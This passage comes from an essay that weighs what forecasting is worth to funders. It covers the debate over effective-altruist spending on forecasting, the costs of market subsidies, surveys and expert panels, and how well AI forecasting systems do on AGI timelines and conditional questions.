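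Forecasts of when AGI will arrive probably influence more money than any of these examples. In a 2024 discussion of a forecasting program announced by Tereick of Open Philanthropy, one commenter guessed that work on AI timelines had shifted more altruistic spending than any other research in recent years. But that work consists largely of models and arguments. Lifland and colleagues, for example, moved their forecasts to 2027 because of METR's estimate.

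Sometimes a forecast counts against a funding decision and the funding doesn't change. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) asked two AI forecasting systems for the chance of a US-China treaty to slow AI, verified by monitoring data centers. They gave 1% and 2.2%. Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, admitted to an "uh oh" moment, because his movement had just put much of its money and energy into such a treaty. He kept his view because he thought the question was unlike those the systems had been shown to forecast well.

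A better reason not to drop the treaty on this evidence is that a grant's value depends on how much it raises the chance of a treaty, which neither system estimated. Raising that chance from 1% to 2% could be worth far more than raising the chance of a minor reform from 60% to 65%. Rosenberg says that forecasts of a policy's effects are often the most helpful to decision-makers, and that prediction markets have no good way to collect them.

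### Should funders stop paying for forecasting?

Abramovitch, once the top-ranked trader on Manifold, now thinks effective altruist funders should stop paying for forecasting. He estimates that they have spent nearly $100 million on it, and he sees no results as concrete as those of other grants, which have freed hens from cages or saved lives with malaria nets. He says that correcting a market from 57% to 53% feels like improving the world but doesn't improve it. He suspects that the funding continues because forecasting is fun and has become part of the community's culture.

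Rosenberg replies that much of the benefit is confidential. He says his institute has informed AI companies' safety policies and advised US national security officials, and he thinks funders should compare it with research groups whose work is also widely cited but hard to value. Abramovitch offered to sign a nondisclosure agreement to see the evidence. Another commenter objected that influence does good only if the forecasts are right. For example, advice based on superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk could have weakened companies' policies.

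*Forecasting is not overrated and it's probably funded*, a reply from an active Manifold user, agrees that spending tens of millions more on forecasting would probably bring a poor return. But it argues that the early money for Metaculus and Manifold was very well spent, because thousands of people now use them for free. It puts Coefficient Giving's forecasting grants at about $50 million over nearly a decade, which it miscalculates as $10 million a year instead of closer to $5 million. Abramovitch answers that Manifold took in about $6 million, or roughly $6,000 per daily user.

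The two sides also disagree about whether forecasting helps funders find good people. Several top forecasters have gone on to respected work in AI safety. Abramovitch thinks that they would have done well anyway and that at most 25 people got their jobs through forecasting. Nobody in the exchange compares the top forecasters with similar people who never forecast.

The example of programs A and B gives a rough way to judge spending on forecasting. If a perfect forecast improves a decision by 6%, then $5 million a year on forecasting pays for itself only if it guides at least $90 million a year of other spending, and imperfect forecasts would need to guide more. Rosenberg notes that governments and philanthropists are spending many billions on AI policy, so forecasts could guide that much. But funders would have to change what they fund because of the forecasts, and there is little public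 evidence that they do.

Coefficient Giving closed its Forecasting Fund in March 2026, before this exchange, though it still makes some forecasting grants from other budgets. The argument is mostly about forecasting as a field, and its outcome matters little for the ten-trader market. Even Rosenberg says prediction markets give people poor incentives to forecast distant or unlikely events.

### What a funder could buy instead

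The table gives rough costs for the alternatives. The figures for liquidity and interest are calculations for a hypothetical real-money market.

| Purchase | Cost |
|---|---|
| Liquidity for one market, so that moving it from 50% to 60% takes $1,000 | Up to $3,100 |
| Interest of 4% on $100,000 of open bets | $4,000 a year |
| A yearly survey on next year's AI progress | About 40 to 80 hours of organizers' time |
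| A repeated expert panel | Part of a $10 million grant |
| A team of human superforecasters | Thousands to tens of thousands of dollars, and weeks of waiting |
| An AI forecasting system | About $8 a question |

Subsidizing liquidity makes a market's price harder to move but does little to reward traders for waiting until the market resolves. With the $3,100 subsidy and Hanson's rule, a trader who correctly believes the chance is 60% can spend $1,000 moving the price from 50% to 60% and expect to gain about $90. That 9% return over three years is less than a savings account paying 4% a year would earn. Paying interest on the bets would fix this, so the subsidy and interest make more sense together. A funder would have to limit the interest to a few named markets, since Manifold's users exploited a scheme that covered the whole site.

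Most funders would do better to pay for a chain of short-dated questions. Suppose there is an even chance that AI reaches some milestone by the end of 2027, and that AGI by 2030 is 45% likely if it does and 9% likely if it doesn't. The overall chance is 27%, so the funder would choose B today. A funder who can wait until 2028 would choose A if AI has reached the milestone and B otherwise. If nothing is lost by waiting, this raises the expected benefit by 0.25 units, which is most of the gain a perfect forecast today would provide. Nobody can check the 45% and 9% judgments before 2030, but the funder knows in advance what to watch for and how to respond.

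Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, explains that writing clear definitions for AI questions takes a lot of work. Several overlapping questions can capture a fuzzy idea like AGI better than any single one, but they take more work and can be dull to answer. They can also attract few forecasters. *Bottlenecks to more impactful crowd forecasting* describes a well-funded AI tournament in which each question drew only 25 to 35.

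Surveys can take little time to set up, though. Eli Lifland says setting up the 2026 edition of a yearly AI forecasting survey took him 18 hours, and guesses that others spent 20 to 60 hours in total. He still considered it a borderline use of time. The survey is meant to show whether AI is moving faster than people expected and who predicts it best, and he doesn't expect the answers to guide big decisions directly.

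The questions should cover more than benchmarks. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that people with excellent records on AI capabilities have done worse on politics, economics and culture, which increasingly determine how AI will go. A funder choosing between lobbying and technical research may need a forecast of what a legislature will do next year more than one of a model's benchmark scores.

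The cost of a repeated expert panel is harder to estimate. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support* records a grant of $10,080,000 in February 2025, but that money supports the whole institute, and LEAP is only one of its projects. The panel also uses a lot of expert time, about 3,000 hours a year if every expert answers each month and takes the median time. Adding one question to an existing panel should take relatively little extra money or time. LEAP could ask its experts the Manifold market's exact question, which would remove the largest source of uncertainty in the pooled estimate.

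### AI forecasting systems

AI forecasting systems are by far the cheapest option. In July 2026, Alexander paid $8 for a FutureSearch forecast of whether the rate of colds in the US would halve by 2040. Five minutes later, he received a forecast of 7% with 212 sources. A rival system, Preseen, gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. This agreement suggests that a funder would have learned little more from a human costing hundreds of times as much, though all three forecasts could be wrong.

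On ordinary questions, such as who will win an election, the systems have since caught up with the best human forecasters. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute announced in July that the systems had probably reached parity with skilled humans on its own benchmark, and that in August they held five of the top ten places in a Metaculus tournament. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete. By November, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) said that the systems equal or beat top humans on such questions.

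These forecasting systems have done worse on AI itself. Alexander writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, shortly before OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. One such surprise would prove little by itself, but it fits the pattern in Todd's list of forecasts that were too slow. A funder who replaced a thin market with one of these systems might get a better-researched number that still underestimates AI progress.

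The systems also have a weaker record on conditional questions, the kind funders most need to ask. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year before Alexander's November post, they did significantly worse on questions such as what would happen to the economy if one party won an election. Experts told Alexander that the systems had probably improved but were still behind top superforecasters on these. To test forecasts of cause and effect, the institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what happens.

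Each question costs so little that a funder can ask these systems many questions and avoid relying on any single answer. For $80, it could ask about AGI by 2030 under ten different definitions. If the answers ranged from 5% to 60%, the funder would know to settle on a definition before arguing about the probability. It could also ask how the chance of AGI would change if a particular milestone were reached next year, and use the answers to choose which short-dated questions to follow. Running similar models ten times on the same question would add much less, since they make many of the same errors.
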